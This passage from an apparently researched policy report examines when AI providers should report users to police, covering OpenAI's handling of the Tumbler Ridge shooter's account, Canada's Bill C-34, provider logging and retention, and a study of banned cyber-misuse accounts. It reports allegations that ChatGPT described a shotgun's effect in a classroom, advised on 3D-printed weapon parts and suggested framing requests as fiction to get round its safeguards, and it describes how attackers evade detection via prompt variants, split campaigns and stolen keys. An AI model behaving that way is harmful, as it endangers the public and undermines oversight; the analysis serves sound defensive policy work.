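O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now find a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also committed to:

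- set up direct points of contact with Canadian police
- improve its detection of banned users who return
- periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence
- direct users in distress to local support

The new standard still concerns imminent and credible risk, but reviewers now accept different evidence of that risk. This change brings the standard closer to what a provider can observe. It also gives reviewers more discretion, so outsiders will find it harder to predict which accounts the company will refer.

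The letter dates the work with experts only to "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it changed the criteria but got no answer. If the new criteria were in force before February 2026, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and perhaps found this one.

Solomon later said that OpenAI had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standard and report any that met it to the RCMP. OpenAI told BetaKit that it was strengthening its criteria but didn't specifically confirm the retroactive review (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Such a review would address a weakness of assessing accounts only once, which is that a case just below the threshold stays closed even if the threshold is later lowered.

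In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company should have alerted law enforcement to warning signs in the conversations. Families and survivors have brought their own claims. No court has yet found OpenAI legally responsible.

Journalists have published more serious allegations about ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes another media report that it advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

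If these allegations are accurate, the dates of the exchanges will matter. Any conversations that reviewers saw in June 2025 would be relevant to assessing their judgement about the referral. Conversations on the second account would suggest a failure to detect a returning user, which a lower referral threshold couldn't have fixed because nobody had flagged that account.

### The risk to innocent users

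A lower threshold means developers report more people who were never going to hurt anyone to the police. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, raised this objection after OpenAI announced its changes. He pointed to parents who were automatically reported for child abuse images after photographing their child in the bath, and to innocent travellers who were put on no-fly lists and struggled to get their names removed (CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026)).

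Threats are harder to judge than images because a reviewer has to decide whether a user is role-playing, describing a fantasy or making a plan, and the text often looks much the same in each case. A novelist, for example, may spend several days writing about gun violence. So few users are planning an attack that even a fairly accurate system will flag many who aren't.

A mistaken referral can also do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because the thoughts frighten them, and they may stop looking for help if they think the police are reading. Geist (2026) argues in *Everything All At Once* that a duty to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely.

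One reply is that the surveillance already exists. OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's account and its staff had read her conversations before anyone discussed a referral. Referring her to the police would have exposed her to more serious consequences, but it wouldn't have required the company to monitor anyone else. This reply works well for accounts that reviewers have already banned for violence, but less well for a general duty to report, because a company that could face penalties for missing a case would have a reason to scan and refer more.

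The lawsuits create a similar incentive. A company that fails to refer a future killer may face claims from dozens of families, while someone the police visit unnecessarily will rarely find out why or have the means to sue. If courts hold OpenAI liable, cautious lawyers may push referral thresholds well below the point where reports are useful to the police.

Leyton-Brown thinks society has a right to regulate the matter rather than leave companies to decide for themselves. He thinks the difficult questions are how monitoring should work and how much privacy users should expect. Bruno similarly rejects both a blanket duty to report every disturbing conversation, which would overwhelm the police, and a private threshold that nobody outside the company can examine.

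Human review before referral prevents some errors, and so does requiring evidence beyond violent language, such as a named victim or access to a weapon. But if reviewers insist on too much of this evidence, they recreate the standard OpenAI used in June 2025. Catching attackers who reveal only part of their plans means accepting some mistaken referrals. How many are acceptable depends partly on what the police do with a referral, since a conversation with a trained mental health worker harms an innocent person far less than a raid does.

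### Canada's proposed disclosure rules

The Canadian government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would regulate large social media services and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. It would not require companies to report users to the police.

It would require each operator to publish a digital safety plan that sets out "the criteria and processes, if any" it uses to decide whether to notify the police about content suggesting a risk of death or serious bodily harm. The plan would also have to give the number of notifications and the circumstances of each. A review after five years would recommend whether Parliament should make notification mandatory.

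The commission could issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. Operators that break the rules could face administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). Courts could impose larger fines for offences.

If these rules had been in force in 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish its requirement of credible and imminent risk, and outsiders could have challenged it before the shooting. However, they wouldn't have learned about Van Rootselaar's account, because the bill only requires companies to report the number of notifications they make, and OpenAI made none in her case. The commission could judge much better whether the threshold was right if companies reported how many accounts reviewers considered referring but didn't.

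Regulations under the bill could add that requirement later. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reproduces the section on safety plans for online services other than social media and chatbots, which allows regulations to require further information. The words "if any" are another weakness, since an operator with no referral policy could apparently comply by disclosing that it has none.

Section 51 would create a separate duty for chatbots. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person, the service would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The provider can observe this trigger because the user expresses it on the service. The duty still might not have applied to Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025, because describing a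 violent scenario isn't the same as expressing an intention to carry it out.

Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a service can't find every such conversation without monitoring all of them. This is true in a narrow sense, but a chatbot already has to process each message to answer it. It could interrupt the conversation automatically without storing a flag or showing the text to an employee. A referral intrudes much more on privacy because people at the company, and then the police, read what the user wrote.

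British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June even though it fell short of what the province wanted (Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she asked for Criminal Code changes that would hold AI companies accountable. Fraser's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also thinks existing offences and the duties in C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

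The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December 2026, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has said he is open to "reasonable" amendments (Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*). Much of the committee's debate has been about the bill's minimum age for social media accounts and its definition of hateful content. Canada has therefore enacted no new rule on referrals since the shooting, and OpenAI still applies its own threshold.

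### Sharing among frontier developers

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious risks from frontier models. The Forum has piloted it among its six member companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Information has to fit one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards.
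- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share likely attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks.

None of the categories requires anyone to have suffered harm, so a company can warn its rivals about a jailbreak the day it finds one, long before most legal duties to report would apply.

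But the agreement covers only some misuse. A new jailbreak invented by a fraudster fits the first category, but if he just asks for polite letters to pensioners, his requests don't fit any category well. Neither do the conversations of a person who describes shootings to a chatbot without attacking its safeguards. If one company closed that person's account, they could open another elsewhere, and the second company would probably get no warning under this agreement.

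The Forum deliberately limits the scope, arguing that a few well-defined risks bring together the technical teams who work on them, and that members are more likely to keep taking part if the information is useful. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and planning for incidents. The list doesn't include passing the information to the police, though a company that searches its own accounts after a warning could presumably refer what it finds there.

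It is hard to tell how well the exchange works. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but doesn't say how many warnings were shared or give examples of attackers they helped to stop. The exchange also has limited membership. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence in 2025 that xAI systematically shared data on incidents with other companies. The Forum hopes to include more developers and is exploring how to share information with governments.

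American law can make it easier for a provider to share a banned user's network address with a competitor than with the police. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give account records that don't reveal the contents of communications, such as a network address, to anyone other than a governmental entity, though other privacy laws may still forbid it. To give the same records to the FBI, the provider needs an emergency, the user's consent, a legal order or another exception.

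## What a model provider can see in its own logs

A hosted model can only answer text that the provider's computers can read, so the provider's software handles every request in readable form, at least briefly. Whether the provider keeps a copy, and whether an employee ever reads it, depends on the product, the contract and the model. Most of what a provider can tell the police, a regulator or a rival company about a user comes from the copies it keeps.

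### What happens when a request arrives

Suppose one of the criminals planning to extort a hospital asks a model for a program that steals passwords. The provider can record information at each of these steps:

1. The request arrives with a login or an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. The account has a name, contact details and a billing history, any of which may be false or belong to someone else.
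2. The connection comes from a network address and a device. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* list IP addresses, device identifiers and authentication details among the data that Google may collect from paying customers.
3. The prompt contains the new message and usually the earlier conversation. It may also contain files, and instructions from the company that built the app.
4. Classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse, score the prompt. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a classifier assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence.
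5. The model produces its output, which classifiers can also score. The provider may block the output at this point.
6. If the model has tools, the output may include a tool call, such as an instruction to search the web or run a command. The result comes back to the model as new input.

OpenAI puts prompts, responses and classifier outputs from its API in "abuse monitoring logs". It classes account information, billing and usage statistics separately as "system data", which contains no customer content. Someone with only system data could see that an account sent 4,000 requests overnight, but not whether the requests were about malware.

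A classifier score is also only an estimate. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording cases in which two automated assessments of the same request disagree. For example, one might rate the wording as harmless while the other rates the meaning as close to that of known dangerous requests. Both a dangerous request disguised as fiction and a novelist's genuine request can produce this pattern.

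### Linking requests across sessions and accounts

A provider can recognise some misuse only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be equally hard to recognise from one message. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, an OpenAI representative describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

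An account identifier links the requests made from one account. A provider can link different accounts by comparing payment details, devices, network addresses and the text itself. For one of its models, Google reserves the right to turn logged text into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are short, overlapping fragments of a text, and two texts that share many of them are probably copies or variants. Software can therefore match texts without showing anyone the originals.

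Links between accounts vary in strength. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, so a shared address is weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. The evidence is much stronger if both accounts also paste in the same unusual piece of unfinished code. A provider that links accounts by mistake can take several innocent users for one determined attacker, and one that misses a link can take a campaign for a few unrelated questions. Both errors matter if a reporting threshold depends on adding up activity across accounts.

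The provider also needs to keep requests long enough to compare them. If it deletes everything after 30 days, a request from 1 March and another from 15 April are never in the logs at the same time. A slow campaign can therefore go undetected, even if the system would have caught the same requests had they all been made within a week.

### When a person reads the logs

Employees read a small selection of conversations, usually after software has flagged them. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan use of the Gemini API for violations, and people then check projects that consistently look suspicious. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, for instance after an automated flag, and the company records each access in a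 log that reviewers can't alter.

A customer's contract can rule out human review of flagged prompts. On Google's cloud platform, authorised employees may read flagged prompts from customers who accepted the standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, according to Google.

Unread classifier scores complicate any deadline that starts when a provider discovers an event. Suppose a classifier gives a conversation a very high score and nobody opens it for three weeks. The evidence was in the company's records the whole time, but no employee knew about it. In California, a developer could argue that an unread score isn't a discovery, and China's duty to report detected misuse has the same ambiguity.

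### Chat, plain API use and agentic use

In an ordinary chat app, the provider runs the whole service and can usually see a full conversation from one account, but not what the user does with the answer. If a criminal copies a password-stealing program to his own computer and closes the browser, the provider learns nothing more unless he comes back with a question, such as why the program stopped working on a hospital's server.

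With plain API use, the customer's software writes and sends the requests. The provider receives whatever text the software includes, which may be a single paragraph without the surrounding conversation. One account may also serve thousands of people.

Agentic use gives the provider much more information, because an agent needs the result of one step to choose the next. In the typical application that Zhang and colleagues describe, the client (the software that coordinates the work) finds out which tools are available and sends the model a prompt that lists them. The model returns a plan for using the tools. The client runs them, collects the results and sends them to the model in another prompt. This cycle can repeat many times.

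If the criminals use an agent inside the hospital's network, the model might issue a command to list the files on a server. The client runs the command and sends the list back through the provider's systems. The provider could then have the names of the hospital's computers, the accounts the agent has taken over and parts of patient records. The hospital's network defenders might not have this information until much later.

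The provider sees only what the client sends back. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the tools for running commands and editing files operate in the customer's environment. One command could copy 10,000 records and return only the word "done", or start a program that runs for hours without contacting the model again. An attacker who controls the client can also alter or leave out results.

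Some agents run on the provider's own machines, where the provider could in principle examine files and network connections as well as the text that the model receives. Anthropic's code execution tool, for example, runs in isolated computing environments called containers, and the company keeps their data for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and undergo a separate check before they act.

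### Visibility at each stage of a cyberattack

The table applies this to the hospital case, with the last stage of the kill chain divided into three as before. "Direct" means the logs contain the activity or its result. "Inferred" means an investigator would have to deduce the activity from other log entries. "None" means the logs normally contain no trace of it. For each stage, the table assumes that the criminals use the model and that the provider keeps the content.

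| Stage | Chat or plain API use | Agentic use | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Direct | Direct | The questions about the hospital and the answers pass through the model, although the purpose may be unclear. |
| Weaponisation | Direct | Direct | The code or the deceptive message is in the output. |
| Delivery | Inferred | Direct | A chat contains only the draft. An agent normally receives confirmation that the message has gone out. |
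| Exploitation | Inferred | Direct | A chat user may paste in an error message from the hospital's computer. An agent receives the results of its commands there. |
| Installation | Inferred | Direct | A chat user may ask how to keep access after a restart. An agent can check that the program is in place. |
| Command and control | None | Direct | Traffic between the hospital and the criminals' server bypasses the provider, unless an agent is giving the commands. |
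| Theft | Inferred | Direct | A chat user may ask for help sorting the stolen records. An agent sees the files it opens or copies, but perhaps not how many. |
| Locking | None | Direct | The criminals can run a finished program without the model. An agent sees whether its command worked. |
| Demand and payment | Inferred | Inferred | The ransom note may be in the output, but the money moves through other companies. |

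Most entries in the agentic column are direct only because the column covers cases where the agent carries out every step. If the criminals use an agent to write the program and then do the rest by hand, the provider sees the same from delivery onwards as in the chat column.

A provider's logs might include the exact command that locked a hospital's computers, but they wouldn't show the deaths, injuries or costs that most American and European thresholds depend on. If the rule were instead based on conduct, such as "an agent ran commands on a system without permission", the provider might have nearly all the facts, except whether the hospital had agreed to a security test.

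### Influence operations and biological weapons

In an influence operation, the provider often has the text and the social media platform has the audience.

| Activity | Visibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring accounts | None | The operators register or buy them elsewhere. |
| Disguising accounts | Direct | The model writes the false biographies or creates the profile pictures. |
| Planning | Direct | The operators may ask for a schedule, a list of topics or a description of the target audience. |
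| Publishing | Inferred | The provider has the drafts, but the posts appear on another company's service. An agent that posts them would make this direct. |
| Reaching an audience | None | Views and replies are on the platform, unless the operators paste them into a request. |
| Returning after removal | Inferred | A sudden request for 50 new identities may follow a ban on the platform. |

A threshold based on coordinated production of false identities would fit what the provider can see in its own logs. The provider would need the platform's help to learn whether anyone read the posts.

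For a biological weapon, visibility nearly ends with the first of the four stages.

| Stage | Visibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Direct | The questions and answers are in the logs, though they may resemble a student's or a researcher's. |
| Acquisition | None | The purchase takes place between the user and a supplier. |
| Production | None | Laboratory work happens offline. |
| Release | None | The act and its victims are outside the provider's systems. |

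The later stages of an attack would show up in the logs only if the user mentioned them, and an attacker who got everything they needed during planning would have no reason to come back. The provider may therefore never have better evidence than it has at the planning stage.

### How long the records last

The examples so far assume that the provider keeps the content. The main developers and cloud companies differ on this, and in 2026 some introduced special terms for their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models its special terms cover: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. AWS's *Data retention* sets out the rules for Amazon Bedrock, which offers customers models from several developers.

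| Service | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or others from harm |
| Anthropic's Covered Models, by default | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days |
| Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag, on any model | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
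| Most of Google's own models on its cloud platform | Prompts under investigation, from customers on the standard online terms | Up to 90 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google's cloud platform | Prompts and responses, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's advanced models on Google's cloud platform | All prompts and responses, unless the developer approves an exemption | Up to 30 days |
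| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on AWS's Bedrock | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |

These terms change over time. In December 2024 Google started keeping prompts and responses from paid use of its Gemini API for 55 days, according to a notice that the programmer Simon Willison published. Anthropic's current position on its less capable models is unclear, because it states that its API doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models, but elsewhere in the same document calls a 30-day setting "standard".

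Thirty days is short compared with the time that can pass between preparation and harm. In the earlier case of the password-stealing program, the attack on the hospital came two months after the provider closed the accounts. Flagged conversations could still exist at that point, but if the provider had never flagged the accounts, the conversations would probably have been deleted about a month before the police asked for them. The provider then couldn't establish whether its model had written the program, so it would have little to report even if it had a duty to report the model's involvement.

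### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because their obligations restrict who may hold their clients' information. Providers generally offer it to approved business customers. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had it, as The Next Web points out.

Even under zero retention, the provider keeps some information. Classifiers can score a request while the model processes it, and the provider keeps billing records, which don't contain the content the customer wants to protect. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years under these terms. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any it flags for manual review. This exception in the retention terms is a direct result of the American duty to report such material.

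When a provider doesn't retain customer data, it mainly loses the ability to compare requests. Until 2026, OpenAI's safety systems for zero-retention customers assessed each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Such a system would have little to detect if an attacker split a campaign into harmless-looking parts.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring data retention for its most capable models, even from customers who had zero-retention agreements. It acknowledged in a risk report that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. In August, OpenAI instead previewed a system that it believes will remove the need for OpenAI to retain data, according to Axios' *OpenAI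 previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer has. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

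Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks examine a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications, so the 30-day rule already has exceptions for the model family that most customers can use.

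Both systems may detect more than single-request checks do, but they leave the provider without the details that a useful report needs. A provider that receives only the label "cyber, high severity" doesn't know which hospital is in danger or whether the user got in, so it can't warn the hospital and has little to tell the police. The customer may know both, but SB 53 doesn't require a customer that merely uses the model, such as a bank, to report.

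This arrangement works best when the attacker is a dishonest employee or an outsider with stolen credentials, because the customer then has good reason to investigate. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the customer would learn from the alert that the checks had flagged something. Limiting the option to approved companies makes it less likely that the customer is the attacker.

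OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for specific models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, and it can't recover conversations it never stored.

### Cloud platforms and other companies' apps

Many customers use a model through a cloud company instead of its developer. AWS runs the models on Bedrock in accounts that it owns and that the models' developers can't access. In Bedrock's default mode, AWS may keep data for safety purposes, but the developer doesn't receive it. AWS gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an example. AWS may give developers classifier metrics, which could alert Anthropic to a pattern but wouldn't include the conversations behind it.

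If a criminal used Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, SB 53 would require Anthropic to report a critical safety incident, but AWS would hold any prompts that were kept. Amazon's duty as a developer would cover only its own frontier models. AWS staff might not have read the prompts. In April 2026, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or outputs. By August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed for storage or review in limited circumstances.

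The companies describe data sharing for the most capable models differently. In June, AWS stated that Bedrock would share prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic. Google likewise requires customers of these models to enable sharing with Anthropic. But Anthropic states that retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. These accounts would be consistent if Anthropic's automated tools analysed the data there without copying it, but none of the three companies says so. The difference could determine whether Anthropic's investigators can open a suspicious conversation themselves or have to ask someone else.

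Apps built on a model add another company between the provider and the user. A tutoring app might send requests from 50,000 students through one account, so the provider sees the app's name, payment details and servers. If one student asks for malware, the provider may have the prompt but no way to identify the person. Blocking the account would also cut off every other student. Anthropic lets business customers create profiles of their own users, which could help tell those users apart, but the profiles depend on the information the app supplies.

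An app's developer may keep logs after the provider has deleted its own. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes Gemini API logs that belong to the app's developer and are separate from Google's abuse-monitoring logs. According to a Microsoft support answer, zero retention on its Azure cloud platform doesn't affect logs that the customer's application creates. Investigators who know which app the attacker used may therefore find the missing conversation in the developer's logs.

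### Stolen keys, several providers and open weights

Requests made with a stolen API key appear under the legitimate customer's name and on its bill. Anthropic reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. An accounting firm's account that suddenly starts scanning hospital networks at night would stand out, but the same activity from a security company's account might not. A provider that reported the account holder without checking for stolen credentials could send the police to the victim.

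An attacker can also use different companies' models for different parts of the work. One provider might see questions about a hospital's suppliers, another an ordinary-looking program for copying files, and a third a letter demanding payment. Only the letter looks clearly criminal, and the attacker may not have named the hospital in it. Each company could apply its threshold correctly and still have too little evidence to report. Sharing indicators helps only if at least one company recognises an indicator in its own logs.

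When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model themselves. Their requests don't reach the developer, so it has no account, prompt, output or classifier score to examine. If the user rents computers from a cloud company, that company will have billing and network records, but it doesn't normally read what customers' programs process.

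The developer of an open-weight model would therefore file almost no reports under a duty to report detected misuse, however many criminals used the model. The developer could still learn of an attack from a victim, a researcher, or police who found the model on a suspect's computer.

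## What records of banned accounts show about stages

A provider's logs can contain evidence from almost any stage of a cyberattack if the attacker uses the model at that stage. Researchers have started to analyse banned accounts to learn how often attackers use models at each stage.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and threat intelligence team identified the accounts. The sample excludes accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify the attacker's methods.

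They summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods described in each summary and matched these to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in the then-current version. The data exclude any method that a summary left out.

The records average about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. These numbers are so close that the researchers probably counted each technique once per account. If so, the data show how many accounts sought help with a technique, but not how often or for how long. An attacker who asked one question about moving through a network would count the same as one who spent a week doing it.

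| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion (any method of avoiding detection) | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Writing malware, the main part of developing capabilities | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code, a form of defence evasion | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools, a form of defence evasion | 54.9% |
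| Lateral movement (going from one compromised computer to others on the network) | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these attackers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to make tools and hide them. Four kinds of activity that usually come late in an attack made up only 8.7% of the 13,873 observations. Impact, ATT&CK's term for damage and disruption, accounted for 2.8%, as did exfiltration, the copying of data out of a network. Privilege escalation, or gaining more powerful access rights, accounted for 2.4%, and lateral movement for 0.7%.

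The share of accounts that used late-stage techniques is a better guide to how many attackers used Claude late in an attack than the 8.7% figure, which is a share of technique observations. If every account had used 16 techniques and exactly one was late-stage, late-stage techniques would make up about 6% of observations, even though every attacker had used the model at a late stage. The share of accounts was 6.5% for lateral movement, and Guru and colleagues put it at 22.5% for privilege escalation and impact.

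### Writing a program and running it

A technique in the data doesn't always show how far the attack had got. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company Verizon, includes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's data, covering 793 accounts over 11 months. Verizon explains that a technique's label covers both writing code for it and getting an agent to carry it out.

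In the hospital example, the criminals might ask a model for a program that copies files and hides from antivirus software. The researchers could record this request as capability development, defence evasion and data collection, although nobody has broken into anything yet. In the kill chain, all of it is weaponisation. Recording requests this way probably explains much of the gap between the 55.9% of accounts recorded as collecting data from a computer and the 6.5% recorded as using lateral movement. Many of the 55.9% may only have been writing programs to steal data.

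The choice between these activities would greatly affect the number of reports. If Anthropic had reported each of these accounts once it found malware development, it would have sent about 11 reports a week. If it had waited for lateral movement, it would have sent about one a week and none about the other 778 accounts. Both figures leave out banned accounts with too little detail to classify. They also leave out mistaken reports about legitimate users, since Anthropic had already judged every account in the study to be malicious.

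### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. The score is the sum of three components:

- Threat (0 to 35 points) covers the attacker's intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection, along with intelligence about them. Claude itself grades technical skill from the prompts and the use of tools.
- Vulnerability (0 to 35 points) covers how far the model can enable the harm and how risky the interface is. The API and agentic coding tools get the most points because they can automate actions.
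- Impact (0 to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences, as assessed by classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such components, because an attack missing any one of them won't succeed. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that an account still stands out when one component is absent or unclear. One of their examples is an attacker who clearly means harm and has built working malware, but has no known victim.

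A hypothetical case shows the difference. A criminal states his intent and takes steps to hide his identity, so he gets 28 of 35 points for threat. He gets 21 of 35 for vulnerability. The multiplied score below treats each component as a fraction of its maximum and scales the result to 100.

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added score | Multiplied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No victim known | 28 | 21 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
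| Police later link the program to a hospital | 28 | 21 | 24 | 73 | 38 |

Multiplication keeps the criminal's score at zero until someone finds the hospital, while addition already gives him 49 points when the provider is still looking at his requests. The zero is a simplification, since an investigator would probably give him some impact points for potential harm.

Under California's reporting threshold, most misuse isn't reportable unless the required harm occurs, however clear the attacker's intent. Anthropic needed a score that could rank accounts before anyone knew about a victim, so it built one from information that a provider can mostly get from its own systems.

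But cases with the same total can differ in important ways. Guru and colleagues also consider an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread from computer to computer. This user might get 5 points for threat, 35 for vulnerability and 9 for impact, which also makes 49. Anthropic would want to improve its safeguards after either case, but the police would have much more reason to investigate the criminal. A reporting rule based only on the total would treat the two alike, so a rule would also need a minimum score for intent. Guru and colleagues present the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not as a prediction that an attack will succeed.

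### Lateral movement and risk

The 54 accounts that used lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Three techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts: remote access to other computers, theft of stored passwords, and installation of web shells, which let an intruder control a server through a web page.

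The way the score works may explain some of this connection. Someone already inside a network is likely to get more points for impact, and Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight. They checked for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing it from the score hardly changed the ranking of accounts (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). They describe no such check for lateral movement, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence that these attackers were more dangerous by any independent measure.

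The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and scored 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to its use of an agent to chain techniques together and choose the next step. ATT&CK had no entry for this when they published the study in June 2026. A threshold based on the number of techniques could therefore have missed this group and flagged low-risk accounts.

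### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Almost all of this increase was a shift from low to medium. In the data that Verizon used, at most seven of the 793 accounts (fewer than 1%) were rated high or critical.

If the two halves of the year contained similar numbers of accounts, about 45% of all accounts rated medium or higher. The boundary between low and medium would then have been close to the median score, so a small increase in scores could move many accounts across it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic might have caught more of the same kind of attackers as before, or learned more about each one.

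The use of particular techniques changed modestly. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, emphasises a shift towards activity inside compromised systems. The figures better fit the description in the full study, which calls this a "subtle directional shift" and finds that heavy use in early stages and light use in late stages remained stable throughout the year.

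### Records from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI noticed a similar concentration on preparation two years earlier. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) covers more than 20 operations that the company had disrupted since the start of that year. The operators most often used OpenAI's models in an "intermediate phase", after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts but before releasing finished posts or malware. OpenAI argued that AI companies could therefore add to what email providers see before this phase and what social media platforms see after it. The finding is mostly of historical interest, because agents can now do much more of an attack themselves.

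By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) finds that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods, and finds no evidence that OpenAI's models gave them new offensive capabilities. In the cyber cases, attackers generally made requests that looked innocent and then probably used the answers elsewhere for malicious purposes, though OpenAI couldn't verify what happened outside its platform.

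Many requests, such as those to translate text, change code or create a website, could have served either harmless or harmful purposes, so OpenAI looks for patterns in a user's behaviour. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, so a scam message in a conversation may have been shared by the intended victim.

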